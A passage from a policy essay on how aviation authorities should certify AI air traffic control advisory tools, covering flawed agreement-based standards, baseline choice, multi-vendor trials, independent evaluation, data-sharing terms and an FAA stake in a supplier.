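Three safe designs fail the agreement standard, while the dangerous one passes. The standard mostly measures how a tool solves conflicts, because safe advisers differ far more often in that than in whether they solve them. A rival that corrected all three of the first tool's bad proposals would score a tenth of a percentage point lower for doing so. A tool could also give dangerous advice in all 300 cases where the standard allows it to differ and still pass.

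The rejected designs are realistic. NATS teaches its trainees to stop a climb 1,000 feet below a crossing aircraft, and EUROCONTROL's plan for ARGOS includes displaying the conflict-free options. The silent adviser might even suit controllers best, since they would still find most conflicts themselves and so stay in practice.

Regulators might still prefer an agreement score, because a computer can produce one in an afternoon, while the other standard takes many days of controllers' time. A small company might prefer the cheaper test even if passing it means imitating the first tool. As a partial compromise, experts could focus on the cases where the tools disagree. For the design that stops climbs and descents, there are 1,140 such cases, which would take 57 hours to review at three minutes each. The experts should also sample the cases where the tools agree, because an imitation may copy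 the first tool's mistakes.

The choice of baseline can restore the first tool's advantage. Suppose controllers resolve conflicts 6.0 minutes ahead without an adviser, 7.0 minutes ahead with the first tool and 6.5 with the silent one. The silent adviser passes against the human-only baseline but might fail against the first tool. The human-only baseline is the fair one for a centre that has never had an adviser. The choice is harder for a centre replacing the first tool because, under European law, a change is compared with the existing service, which already includes that tool. The authority could therefore reasonably accept the silent adviser in one centre and refuse it in another.

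### Remedies and their costs

Outcome-based requirements, such as the separation and workload standard, leave the most room for later designs. But a small company may not know what evidence the authority will accept, and Stern's results suggest that this uncertainty delays approval by months. The authority should therefore also publish at least one accepted method and make it practical to use alternatives. It could promise to decide on any alternative within six months and publish each one it accepts, so that later applicants can build on it. This requires skilled staff, and an authority in a hurry could accept a weak method.

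Open test scenarios are cheap, and Project Bluebird's open simulator gives developers a starting point. But if all the scenarios come from the first provider's archive, they will contain the traffic its tool was developed on. Several providers should contribute scenarios, and the authority should keep some of them unpublished.

Trials with several vendors are the best protection against relying on a single supplier's data and measures. They also use controllers' time efficiently, because the tools can be compared with the same baseline. Ruling out a tripling of last-minute alerts took about 6,500 sector-hours for each arm of the two-sector trial. Testing three tools against one baseline would take four arms, or 26,000 sector-hours, which is 2.2 years in the two sectors. Three separate trials would take six arms, or 39,000 sector-hours, which is 3.3 years. Controllers would have to learn three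 tools and might confuse them, but running all three in shadow mode on the same traffic avoids that.

The United States already partly requires independent evaluation. According to the lawmakers' letter published by Rep. Ocasio-Cortez's office (2026), the White House memorandum on AI lists traffic control systems among high-impact uses, which need an impact assessment with independent review. Setting aside 1 percent of ASI's contract for outside evaluation would provide about $730,000 a year. Finding independent evaluators is harder than paying for their time, because many people who understand flow management have worked for the FAA, an airline or a supplier. The evaluator should at least answer to someone other than the programme's managers and be free to publish.

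The authority needs to put data-sharing terms in the contract before awarding it. A supplier on a fixed price will resist extra work later, or charge for it, and by then the buyer can't turn to another supplier. It is unclear what ASI's contract requires. Good terms would give the authority the logs and event definitions, and give rivals the same live data as the platform owner's own tool, with the same delay. Airlines will want their commercial plans kept out, which may make the data less useful. To reward the first supplier, the authority could keep the trial logs from competitors for a limited time. US drug law similarly protects a new drug, generally for up to five years, from generic applications that rely on its data. A year or two would suit fast-changing software better, and the authority should be able to use the logs from the first day.

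Disclosing committee members' interests takes almost no effort but is a weak safeguard by itself. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that advisers in an experiment gave more biased advice when they had disclosed a conflict of interest, and that the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. EASA already requires outside experts to declare their interests. It would be more useful to publish who proposed each technical limit and which of the proposer's products would meet it, though some companies might then send fewer experts.

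Expiry dates stop the first trial's figures from becoming permanent, but they also create uncertainty for later entrants who have just built a product to meet those figures. Small rivals may also be unable to afford to argue their case at every renewal, as a large incumbent can. The authority can limit these problems by letting only the numbers expire, keeping the underlying duty, and giving suppliers time to adapt approved products.

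None of these remedies would deal fully with an FAA stake in ASI. The FAA's internal overseer, AOV, reports to the Administrator, whose agency would hold the shares. The GAO can audit SMART but can't approve or suspend it. If the deal goes ahead, Congress could give another body the power to stop SMART on safety grounds, but this would slow some decisions and duplicate expertise the FAA already has. It would be simpler for the FAA to let the term sheet expire.
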